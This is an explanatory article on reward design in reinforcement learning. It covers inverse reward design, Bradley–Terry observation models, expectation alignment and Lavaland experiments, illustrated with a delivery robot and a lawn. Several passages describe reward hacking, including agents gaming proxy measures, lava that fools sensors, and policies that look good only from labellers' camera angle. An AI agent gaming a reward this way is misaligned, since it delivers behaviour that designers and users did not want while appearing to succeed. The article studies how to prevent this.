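# Combining a designer's reward function with human comparisons, corrections and demonstrations when they conflict

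## What a designed reward says and what comparisons and demonstrations add

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, by trial and error. A reward function scores what the agent does, and training shifts its behaviour toward whatever scores well. Very often a designer writes the reward function by hand, and it seldom captures everything the designer wanted. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the usual remedy, in which the designer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches what it does, edits the function to remove whatever rewarded the bad behaviour, and repeats the process.

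People can also express what they want by comparing two runs of behaviour and picking the better one, correcting part of a run, or demonstrating the task themselves. Several methods combine this evidence with the designer's written reward, but in all of them the two often favour different behaviour.

The designed reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the function the designer writes down. The true reward is the function that would express what the designer or user wants in every situation, and nobody observes it directly. Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations are called instance-level feedback because each is a judgement on particular behaviour.

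### Rewards as weighted sums of features

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard formal model of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent picks an action in the current state and collects a reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on that state and the action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones discounted. A policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

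Nothing in this picture fixes where the reward comes from or what shape it has. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use a shape that recurs throughout the work on combining sources, the linear reward:

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is a list of its measurable features (minutes taken, dollars spent), and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. A negative weight marks something to avoid. A policy can produce different trajectories by chance, so researchers summarise it by its feature expectations, the average feature totals across those trajectories. Under a linear reward, a policy's expected reward is the sum of those averages, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

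Multiplying every weight in a linear reward by ten doesn't change how it ranks trajectories. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, conclude that only the direction of the weight vector w matters. They defend the linear form because it keeps the computation feasible, people can read it, and the features can capture any nonlinearity. The reward then depends heavily on the features. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a linear reward requires good features to be known in advance, and that most recent work on learning rewards from feedback uses neural networks instead.

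Shi and Knox's driving example shows how much can be lost when a goal is turned into a feature. They turn "drive safely" into "minimize collisions", and then into peak acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), because a computer can measure those. But a car that runs a red light smoothly scores well on both. Shi and Knox recognize that an agent can game such measures, and they advise using several at once, so that an agent can game them all only by behaving close to the way the designer intended.

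### General statements and particular judgements

The great advantage of a designed reward is that it assigns a number to any trajectory, including those in places the designer never saw. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as descriptive feedback, which concerns the task as a whole, whereas most other feedback concerns a particular piece of behaviour. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction, with descriptive feedback at the level of features and the other kinds mainly at the level of instances.

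You can't tell from the reward formula whether a weight of zero on a feature means that the designer considered the feature and didn't care about it, or never thought of it.

Instance-level feedback has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a grid on which a robot must reach a goal and a rug lies in the way. The candidate rewards have three weights: one for avoiding the rug, one for not getting it dirty, and one for reaching the goal. A person compares a trajectory across the rug with one around it and picks the one around. That choice rules out the half of the weight space in which walking on the rug is good. It gives no information about the goal, because both trajectories end there, so a robot with only this comparison to learn from would have no reason to move.

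A demonstration narrows the possible reward weights further. Someone who walks around the rug to the goal implicitly chooses that path over every other, including those that never reach the goal and those that graze the rug's edge. The demonstration therefore also rules out weights that make the goal bad or a dirty rug good. Still, no choice among the available options can distinguish two rewards that give each of those options the same score, and those rewards may score the options in another room differently.

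Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, describe the problems with using only a designed reward or only corrections. If the reward is accurate but sparse, such as one that gives points only for arriving, the agent learns very slowly. If it is detailed but contains errors, it trains a policy that the designer won't accept. Learning from corrections alone requires asking a human too many questions, and the agent picks up the human's mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues note a further problem with demonstrations, which is that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

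Jiang and colleagues combine a designed reward with human feedback on the intuition that the two tend to be wrong in different situations, so each can make up for the other. They report support for this from Atari games and simulated highway driving. The argument depends on the errors differing, so it fails when the designer and user overlook the same thing.

### A delivery robot and a lawn

The running example is a robot that carries parcels from a garden gate to a front door. A lawn lies between the gate and the door, and a paved path runs around it. The designer's reward puts a negative weight on travel time and no weight on anything else. The robot's sensors can tell grass from paving, so "grass crossed" is available as a feature, but its weight is zero because the designer forgot to include it. Under the designed reward, the best route goes straight across the grass. The user who lives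 there sees both routes and prefers the path.

The designed reward should still count, because delay is bad at every house on the round and the user's answer concerned only one lawn. The user's answer should count too, but it isn't obvious how widely to apply it. The user might not prefer the path if the detour took ten minutes, and the neighbours might not feel the same way about their own lawns.

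### How reliably a choice follows the reward

To learn from the user's answer, a method needs an observation model: the probability that a person gives a certain piece of feedback if a certain reward is the true one. For comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B a logistic (S-shaped) function of their difference in reward:

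P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person's choice follows the true reward. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, whatever the options. If A is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. A larger difference in reward has the same effect as a larger β, so people make mistakes mostly when the two options have similar rewards.

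Jeon and colleagues extend the same idea beyond comparisons. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and make the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × its reward). This gives the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options, and a model of demonstrations when the options are all possible trajectories. For a physical correction, the options are the pushes the person could have given the robot. Writing a reward also counts as a choice, from among the rewards the designer could have written.

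As β goes to infinity, the probabilities become constraints that require the chosen option to be the best one. Shi and Knox use such constraints. Each answer cuts the set of remaining possible weights roughly in half, so the number of questions grows only with the number of features times the logarithm of the precision wanted. Their procedure also never asks a question that earlier answers have settled, so the answers cannot contradict one another. They count this as a benefit, but it is one only if the person is always right. A single mistaken answer permanently rules out the true weights, and later answers cannot reveal the mistake because they cannot contradict it.

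A finite β avoids that, but someone has to choose its value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that researchers often use a fixed, heuristic value for all types of feedback. Part of the difficulty is that doubling β and halving every weight leaves every probability unchanged, so the answers alone cannot determine β. Kaufmann and colleagues report that estimating it requires a calibration task, in which the researchers already know what reward the person is pursuing, and for most real tasks no such calibration task exists.

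They also describe a variant that limits how much one answer can count by assuming that the person follows the model 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random. Each answer then has a probability of at least 5%, so one comparison can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by a factor of at most 19. Under plain Bradley–Terry with β = 1, if one candidate favors the first option by ten units of reward and the other favors the second by ten, a single comparison shifts the odds by a factor of about 22,000.

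### Bayes' rule for two sources

With an observation model for each source, probability theory supplies a way to combine them:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of source 1 × likelihood of source 2

Each candidate for the true reward gets a score, which is the product of three numbers: how plausible the candidate was beforehand (the prior), the probability that the designer would have written this designed reward if the candidate were true, and the probability that the user would have given this feedback if the candidate were true. Rescaling the scores to sum to one gives the posterior, a probability distribution over possible true rewards. Jeon and colleagues extend the product to any number of sources, with a separate β for each.

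Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) state in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that the rule holds only if the sources are independent given the true reward. In the delivery case, this means that someone who already knew the true reward could not predict the user's answer any better by also seeing the designer's formula. The condition holds if the designer and the user make mistakes for unrelated reasons, but it fails if the robot's screen marks the lawn route as "recommended" before the user answers. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this sort of anchoring, in which people's answers drift toward predictions the system has shown them. When this happens, the product counts the designer's view twice.

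The choice of β matters a great deal here. Suppose that one candidate reward puts A ahead of B by d units, and a rival candidate puts B ahead by the same amount. An answer in favour of A multiplies the odds for the first candidate by exp(βd). An answer at β = 2 therefore moves the odds as far as two independent answers at β = 1. When the designed reward and the user's feedback disagree, a default value that somebody typed in can settle which of them wins. (Krasheninnikov and colleagues also show that the rule can break down altogether when an observation model is wrong.)

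### Why the sources disagree

Two sources conflict when they favour different behaviour, or when no single reward makes both of them probable. Four causes account for much of it:

- An omitted feature: the delivery robot's reward has no term for grass.
- A wrong trade-off: a travel assistant's reward includes both price and flight time, but prices an hour of Alice's time too high.
- A human error or bias in the feedback: Alice wants to eat healthily, but picks cake over avocado toast in moments of weakness.
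- A designer who misjudges the environment: an engineer expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, and it meets lava.

The cake and flight examples come from Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings favour cheap ones. The nine-hour flight is best if she values an hour at less than 25 cents, and the one-hour flight is best if she values it at more than $3. Each of the other two is best for some value in between. So her statement and her bookings can both be roughly right about what matters to her, yet following either one alone would put her on a flight at one end of the list when she would be happiest with one in the middle.

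The lava example comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and it shows that the causes overlap. The engineer's reward was fine for the places she had in mind, but it left out lava because she misjudged where the robot would go.

Kaufmann and colleagues collect figures on how often people agree when judging texts for language-model training. In an early project, researchers choosing the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%, and with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. In a later project that kept in close touch with its labellers, researchers and labellers agreed 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from differences in taste, and a low β describes carelessness much better than differences in taste.

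Bias is a worse problem than noise because it doesn't average out over many answers, as the random error represented by β does. In one robot-control experiment, the agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the labellers' camera angle. More comparisons from the same camera would only have concentrated the posterior on the wrong reward. Chatbot raters, similarly, tend to favour assertive answers over factual ones, since facts take effort to check.

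In the lawn example, a wrong trade-off is the only cause we can rule out by arithmetic. Travel time is the only term in the designed reward, and any negative weight on it favors the shorter route. Either the reward lacks a term for grass, or the user's answer was a slip or a habit. A single comparison can't tell us which explanation is right. Asking again would help to expose a slip, but a user answering out of habit would give the same answer every time.

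## Reading a designed reward as evidence: inverse reward design and expectation alignment

Whether the delivery robot's designer and user really disagree depends on where the designer tested the robot. If she watched it cut across lawns and still left the weight on grass at zero, the zero is evidence about what she wants. If she tested it only on paved streets, any weight on grass would have produced the same behaviour, and she had no reason to think about it. The formula is the same in both cases, so the robot can't distinguish them from the formula alone. In inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced, the robot therefore treats the designed reward as an observation about the true reward and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

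They compare this to how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. In IRD, the robot is the listener, and the alternatives are the other rewards the designer could have written.

### The designer's problem, run backwards

The designer has a true reward in mind but can't write it down. She has a model M of the environment where she expects the robot to work, a set of rewards she can write, and an idea of how the robot will behave under each. She tries to pick the reward that produces the best behaviour in M, as judged by the true reward. In inverse reward design (IRD), the robot knows M, the set of rewards she could write and the one she picked, and it infers what the true reward might be.

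The key assumption is that designers tend to pick rewards that produce truly good behaviour in the test environment. It makes no claim about any other environment. Written as an observation model, it is:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ denotes the designed weights, w\* the true weights, and ξ a trajectory that the robot produces in M by optimising w̃, perhaps slightly imperfectly. The expectation is the true value of the resulting behaviour, and β is the designer's reliability. Since the reward is linear, the expectation equals w\*·φ̃, where φ̃ is the robot's feature expectations in M. The designed weights therefore affect the formula only through the behaviour they produce, so two designed rewards that produce the same behaviour in M are the same evidence.

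Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over candidate true weights w:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃′) dw̃′

The integral in Z(w) runs over every reward w̃′ that the designer could have written, and φ̃′ is the behaviour each would have produced. Z(w) changes with the candidate w, so it doesn't cancel as normalising constants often do in Bayesian calculations. It is also very hard to compute. For each term, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out how it would behave under that alternative reward, and there may be infinitely many alternatives. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

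Leaving out Z(w) would make the inference badly wrong. Suppose every route in the test garden begins with a metre of turf by the gate. The term exp(β w·φ̃) is then larger for candidates that put a positive weight on grass, because every trajectory includes some, so without Z(w) the robot would conclude that the designer likes it to drive on turf. Dividing by Z(w) cancels this bonus, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the features leaves the posterior unchanged.

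They approximate Z(w) in two ways. The first, Sample-Z, draws a finite set of reward weights, plans with each, and sums over the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself in the sum. The second, MaxEnt-Z, replaces the integral over alternative rewards with one over alternative trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns IRD into a version of inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. The robot plans with the designed reward in M, records the resulting feature expectations, and then infers the true reward as if it had seen β demonstrations with those features. A designed reward with β = 5 therefore has about as much influence as five demonstrations, which makes it easy to weigh against a user's real demonstrations.

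One argument for reading a reward through the behaviour it produces draws on a comparison Hadfield-Menell made in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). A person could communicate goals to a robot by acting roughly as they want it to act, or by using their actions as an arbitrary code for a list of numbers. The code can carry unlimited information, but if the robot decodes it wrongly, there's no bound on how bad the outcome can be. Acting naturally carries less information but is much more robust, because it only requires that people can do approximately what they want. A robot that takes a written reward literally relies on the code. IRD recovers some of the robustness by keeping only the behaviour that the reward produced in M.

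### Why a written zero need not mean indifference

Split the candidate weights into w_g, the weight on grass, and u, the weights on everything else. Suppose that the amount of grass crossed is the same number c on every trajectory in M (zero, if M has no grass). Then the likelihood is:

exp(β w_g c) · exp(β u·φ̃_u) / [exp(β w_g c) · ∫ exp(β u·φ̃′_u) dw̃′]

The two factors containing w_g cancel, so the designed reward is equally probable whether grass is terrible or wonderful. Given the other weights, the posterior on the grass weight is therefore just the prior. Any other weight the designer might have written for grass, such as +5, would be as uninformative as zero.

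A numerical example with the delivery robot illustrates the contrast. Suppose the direct route takes two minutes and the path takes four, and each minute subtracts one unit from the true reward. Candidate A for the true reward has no penalty for grass, while candidate B subtracts four units for crossing the lawn. To keep the sum over alternatives short, suppose also that the designer could have written only two rewards, one that counts only time and one that adds a large grass penalty, and that the robot always takes the best route under the reward it is given.

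If the test environment has a lawn, the time-only reward sends the robot across it, a route with a true value of −2 under A and −6 under B. The other reward sends the robot around the lawn, for a true value of −4 under both. At β = 1, a designer writes the time-only reward with probability 88% if A is true and 12% if B is true, so observing that reward shifts the odds toward A by a factor of 7.4. If the test environment is all paving, both rewards produce the same route, so each has a probability of 50% whichever candidate is true, and the odds don't change.

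The user prefers the path, and at β = 1 that answer shifts the odds toward B by the same factor of 7.4. If the designer tested the reward with a lawn present, the two pieces of evidence conflict and cancel exactly, leaving the robot with its prior. If the test was on paving, the designer's reward provides no evidence about grass, so the user's answer is the only evidence and there is no conflict.

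The same algebra applies to features that always vary together. If two sensors gave identical readings throughout testing, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights. So if a designer put all the weight on the first sensor and none on the second, that is no evidence that she trusts the first one more.

### Planning with uncertain weights

Uncertainty about a weight doesn't change behaviour by itself. A robot that maximises expected reward over the posterior acts as if the true weights were the posterior's mean. If the prior on an untested feature is symmetric around zero, its mean is zero, and the robot behaves as it would with the literal designed reward.

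Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They draw a set of weights w_i from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score across the set is highest:

ξ\* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

One detail that mattered a lot was whether to find the worst sample once for the whole trajectory, as in the formula, or separately at each time step. The step-by-step version is more cautious, since a different sample can be the worst at every step, and it proved substantially more robust. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests this is because only a finite number of samples were available. The step-by-step version works if each type of terrain gets a low reward from at least one sample, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that gives all of them a low reward.

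The other detail was the zero point of the feature scale, which affects worst-case planning but not ordinary expected-reward planning. If the scale is shifted so that one of two actions has all-zero features, that action's reward is zero under every sample, and the robot picks it unless every sample favours the other action. The choice of zero point therefore determines what the robot does when it's unsure. If the initial state counts as zero, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average behaviour from the test environment counts as zero, it tries to do what it did in testing. This second option performed best, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that was because their deployment maps looked much like their test maps. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

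### Lavaland

The experiments take place in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. Under the true reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The test map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The deployment maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, a terrain the simulated designer never considered.

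There were four conditions:

- Side effects: the robot has a feature for each terrain type, including lava, but lava never occurred in testing.
- Reward hacking, meaning a high score on the designed reward through behaviour that is poor under the true one: two sensors agree about every cell in testing, but in deployment lava looks like grass to the first and like the target to the second.
- Raw observations: the robot has no terrain features at all, only 50 numerical readings per cell, whose typical values differ by terrain. The designed reward comes from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
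- Classifier features: the readings first go through a classifier that knows only dirt, grass and target, and the designed reward puts weights on its output.

In the first two conditions the researchers drew the designed reward at random. In the other two they set it to +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. They compared a robot that optimised the designed reward literally with robots that used IRD under each approximation of Z(w), measuring the fraction of runs in which each robot entered a lava cell.

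IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions with terrain features. They also avoided it with raw observations, although nobody had built a lava detector. Lava gives readings unlike those of the other terrains, so some linear rewards that fit the test behaviour penalise it, and the worst-case planner takes those rewards into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the rates only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. Its axis runs to 40% for the first two conditions and to 80% for the last two.

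Every method had much more trouble with classifier features. The classifier has to assign each lava cell to one of its categories, and with several lava cells on a map, there's a fair chance that it labels at least one as the target. IRD was affected too because its inference used the classifier's output, which had lost much of the information that distinguished lava. This condition is the closest to ordinary engineering practice, in which a perception system sorts sensor data into a few named categories before any reward is computed.

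These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but they are little evidence about real designers, because no person wrote any of the rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planner in a preliminary comparison that used the same feature set-ups as the first two conditions, so the results in those conditions are probably somewhat inflated. They acknowledge that their error model is simple, since it treats each error as independent of the last, and they list biased designers and studies with human subjects as future work.

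A robot that avoids whatever it's uncertain about will avoid lava, but it will also avoid untested terrain that happens to be a pot of gold. The delivery robot would detour around gravel, doormats and fallen leaves if the test streets had none of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the solution to be using the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up.

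Caution also can't help when a feature is missing. If the robot's map recorded each terrain only as a red, green and blue value, probably no linear reward on those three numbers would come close to the true one, and the posterior would be spread over candidates that are all wrong. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, said to Hadfield-Menell that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth altogether. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and said that many of the failures people worry about stem from missing features in particular. His example was Facebook, which he said had features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it. He said it takes a long time to discover a gap like that, and also a long time to build a measure of the missing feature into the system.

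### One designed reward per environment

If a designed reward is evidence about one environment, a designer can supply several. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, start from a common frustration: a designer adjusts the reward to fix the behaviour in one test environment and breaks it in another. They let her write a separate reward w̃_i for each environment M_i and multiply the evidence:

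P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M_N)

The separate rewards can look contradictory without being in conflict. Suppose the designer gives grass a weight of zero for a paved street and −4 for a garden. Averaging the formulas would give −2, a weight she had no reason to choose for either environment. In the product, the street's reward provides no evidence about grass, so that evidence comes only from the garden's. The product assumes that she writes each reward independently, so it counts some of her choices twice if she starts each new reward by copying the last.

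Ratner and colleagues tested this on 30 people in a grid world and 60 people planning the motion of a simulated robot arm around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set feature weights with sliders, both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average. It led to 69.8% less regret (true reward lost compared with the best policy) in new environments, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

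Part of that gain could have come simply from treating rewards as evidence. To check, the researchers also applied IRD to the jointly designed rewards. This lowered regret, but separate design still did significantly better. Its advantage was clearest when each grid contained three or four of the five terrain types. The methods performed about equally with only two types, because the trade-off was trivial, and with all five, because the designer had to set every weight every time. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

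The studies left out the hardest part of a designer's job, though, which is deciding what the robot should do. Participants saw the desired trajectory and only had to find weights that reproduced it. Ratner and colleagues aimed to make rewards easier to write, and because they plan with the posterior's mean, their robot doesn't plan cautiously around terrain that appeared in none of the environments.

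### A reward for the world the designer imagines

IRD computes how the robot would behave in the test environment and assumes that the designer more or less approved of that behaviour. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, doubt that designers know this behaviour so well. On their account, a designer starts with expectations about which states the robot should reach and which it should never enter. She then writes a reward that would meet those expectations if the world and the robot's abilities were as she believes. If her beliefs are wrong, the reward can fail even if she reasoned perfectly from them.

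Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with three states. The robot starts in the first and can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which takes it to the unsafe state. They use this example to prove that there may be no reward that works both in the world the designer imagines and in the real one. They conclude that looking for the true reward makes no sense here, and that the robot should try to recover her expectations instead.

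The proof depends on how their formal model defines rewards. A reward attaches to an action taken in a state, and the robot can't act in the end states, so the designer can only reward pressing one switch or the other. If she could reward being in the safe state, that reward would produce the right behaviour in both worlds. The example is best taken as a warning about rewarding means rather than ends. Such rewards are fairly common because, as Mechergui and Sreedharan note, people often write their idea of the solution into the reward along with the goal.

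Expectation alignment represents expectations as limits on occupancy frequency, which is how often a policy visits a state, with later visits discounted. "Never enter this state" means a frequency of zero, and "visit this state" means a frequency above zero. A reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates at least one expectation.

Their algorithm handles just those two kinds of expectation, forbidden states and goal states. It also assumes that the robot knows the designer's imagined world, and that she would accept every policy that is optimal there. Two conclusions follow:

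- If some optimal policy in the imagined world visits a state, that state can't be forbidden, or she would have written a different reward.
- If some optimal policy there skips a state, that state can't be a goal.

This leaves a list of possibly forbidden states, which no optimal policy visits, and a list of possible goals, which every optimal policy visits. The lists include all the real forbidden and goal states, but also many states that are neither.

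To build the lists, the algorithm solves linear programs, optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints that standard software handles quickly. The variables x(s,a) are the frequencies with which the robot takes action a in state s. To test whether a state s_i belongs on the forbidden list, the program is:

maximise Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a) + α·Σ_a x(s_i,a), subject to Σ x(s,a)·r(s,a) = V\*

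V\* is the best value that the designed reward allows in the imagined world, so the constraint admits only optimal policies. Further constraints ensure that the frequencies are possible under that world's dynamics. The term with α is a bonus for visiting s_i. If the solution never visits s_i despite the bonus, no optimal policy does, and s_i goes on the list. To find possible goals, the program adds a constraint that s_i is never visited. If no optimal policy satisfies it, s_i may be a goal.

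The robot then looks for a policy in the real world that avoids every possibly forbidden state and visits every possible goal. Another linear program relaxes these requirements with a slack variable for each state and minimises the total slack. (As printed, the constraint for goals requires only a frequency of at least zero, which any policy satisfies, so a working version needs a small positive number there.) If the total is zero, the policy meets every expectation the designer could have, and the robot acts without asking questions. Otherwise, the requirements clash at the states with positive slack, and the robot asks the designer "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit this one?" Each answer either drops the requirement or makes it firm, and the program runs again. In the worst case, the robot asks about every state.

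In the delivery example, suppose the designer knew about the lawn but believed that the robot's wheels couldn't manage grass. In her imagined world the path is the only way to the door, so no optimal policy touches the lawn, and every patch of it goes on the forbidden list. The robot can actually cross the lawn, but the path still exists and satisfies every requirement, so the robot takes it without asking anything. If a parked car blocked the path, the robot would have to ask. It would also be unsure whether she wanted it to reach the paving behind the car, which counts as a possible goal because every optimal policy in her imagined world goes over it.

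Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes with five random layouts. In each, they gave the designer a false belief, such as a wrong location for an obstacle or ignorance of a movable walkway. One of the two comparison methods, an earlier technique that asks about side effects, failed to solve any problem within 30 minutes. They label the other inverse reward design. The largest grids gave these averages:

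| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Seconds | Expectations broken by the "IRD" comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The number of questions is encouraging, given that an 11 × 11 grid has 121 states to ask about. The last column is much weaker evidence. To save computation, Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the posterior, the central part of IRD. Their substitute assigns a high reward to every possible goal and a negative one to every possibly forbidden state, and optimises the result. It has no worst-case planning and can't ask questions. The expectation-alignment robot received correct answers from the simulation whenever it asked, and it had an exact model of the designer's false beliefs,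 so any policy it returned was guaranteed to meet every expectation. The comparison shows that asking works better than guessing from the same two lists, but not how real IRD would have done.

### What goes wrong when a robot uses the wrong account

The right account depends on whether the designer watched the robot run or only imagined how it would behave. Studies of how designers test rewards give some evidence of how common each case is.

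Suppose the designer only imagined the environment, and the robot applies IRD using the real environment as M. In the switch example, her reward leads to the unsafe state in the real environment. The robot computes that behaviour, assumes that she more or less approved of it, and infers that she prefers the unsafe state. A higher β makes the robot more confident in this mistaken inference. The same error occurs in the lawn example. She assigned zero to grass because of a false belief about wheels, but the robot calculates that her reward sends it over a lawn that was already in the environment, and the odds shift by a factor of 7.4 toward grass being fine.

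IRD can avoid this if the robot knows what she imagined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define M as the environment where the designer believes the robot will work, and the algebra holds even if that belief is false. If M is the world she imagined, her reward leads to the safe state there, so the robot infers that she values safety and presses the other switch. Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their theorem rules IRD out because IRD infers one reward that applies in both worlds. That follows only if the true reward must be defined over switches, as the designed one is, but IRD defines the set of possible true rewards separately from the set of rewards the designer can write. The real obstacle is finding out what she imagined, which is also an obstacle for expectation alignment.

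Now suppose that she tested carefully and the reward was right for the test environment, but the deployment environment contains something new, as in Lavaland. The behavior of expectation alignment then depends on how the robot describes its states. If a state includes the type of terrain, lava states never occur in the designer's world, so no optimal policy visits them and they go on the forbidden list. The robot avoids them or asks. But if a state is only a position on the grid, a cell that she believed to be dirt may lie on one of her optimal routes. The algorithm then infers that the cell can't be forbidden, and the robot drives into the lava without asking. In this case expectation alignment treats her failure to mention lava as permission to enter it, whereas IRD would not treat it as evidence.

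Expectation alignment also discards trade-offs. A designer might test the robot in a dozen gardens and adjust the weights until it crosses a lawn only when the detour is longer than five minutes. IRD can apply that trade-off in a garden she has never seen. The expectation-alignment algorithm keeps only two lists of places, so in a new garden with a six-minute detour it may have to ask her whether the lawn is forbidden. Neither yes nor no would be correct, because whether the robot should cross depends on the length of the detour.

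## Updating a designed reward with demonstrations and comparisons in one probability model

Inverse reward design gives the robot a probability distribution over true rewards, which later evidence can update. If the user rejects a shortcut across the lawn, the robot can combine that answer with what it inferred from the designer's formula. To do so, it needs both kinds of evidence in the same mathematical form. Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice model provides this form by treating all feedback as noisy choices between options.

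### The options behind each kind of feedback

To use a kind of feedback in this way, a researcher has to specify the options and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. This function is needed because the true reward scores only behaviour and cannot score a formula or a sentence directly.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | Behaviour each option stands for |
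|---|---|---|
| Designed reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot would do under that reward in the training environment |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory itself |

The designed-reward row uses the observation model from inverse reward design, and the training environment is the one where the designer tried out her reward. The same method works for feedback that doesn't look like a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead, so the options are "off" and "carry on". "Off" stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is from then on.

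In a comparison the person sees both options, but for demonstrations and designed rewards the researcher has to guess which options the person was choosing from. Suppose the user steers the robot along the path only because she can't get it over the kerb onto the lawn. If the robot counts the lawn route among her options, it will wrongly infer that she dislikes driving on grass.

For a designed reward r̃, a demonstration ξ_D and a preference for trajectory A over trajectory B, the joint posterior is:

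P(r | r̃, ξ_D, A over B) ∝ P(r)
 × exp(β₁ E[r(ξ) | r̃]) / Σ_c exp(β₁ E[r(ξ) | c])
 × exp(β₂ r(ξ_D)) / Σ_ξ exp(β₂ r(ξ))
 × exp(β₃ r(A)) / [exp(β₃ r(A)) + exp(β₃ r(B))]

The expectations in the second line are over the robot's behaviour in the training environment, and c runs over the rewards the designer could have written.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Suppose a person chooses options that are, on average, ε worse than the best one. Many probability distributions have that average. The exponential one has the highest entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the average. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

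The formula contains only one r, so it assumes that the designer and the user want the same thing. If they want different things, it treats the difference as an error by at least one of them. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between designers' and users' objectives isn't clear. They add that adapting a system to its users takes control away from its designers, which might be fine for a home robot but not for a self-driving car.

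Multiplying the terms also assumes that pieces of feedback are independent given r. This fails when people can choose how to respond, because their choice is also evidence. Switching a robot off is more informative if the person could have nudged it instead. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava with both kinds of feedback available, and it learned more when it took the unused option into account. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate ended up with substantially wrong beliefs and higher regret.

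One case study combined a designed reward with other feedback for a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. It started with 1,371 candidate weight vectors and treated all feedback as hard constraints. A designed reward that worked in two training environments still left candidates that behaved badly in two test environments. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison eliminated those candidates. All the feedback came from the same known weights, so it couldn't conflict. With conflicting feedback, the hard constraints might have left no candidates.

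### Two rejected shortcuts

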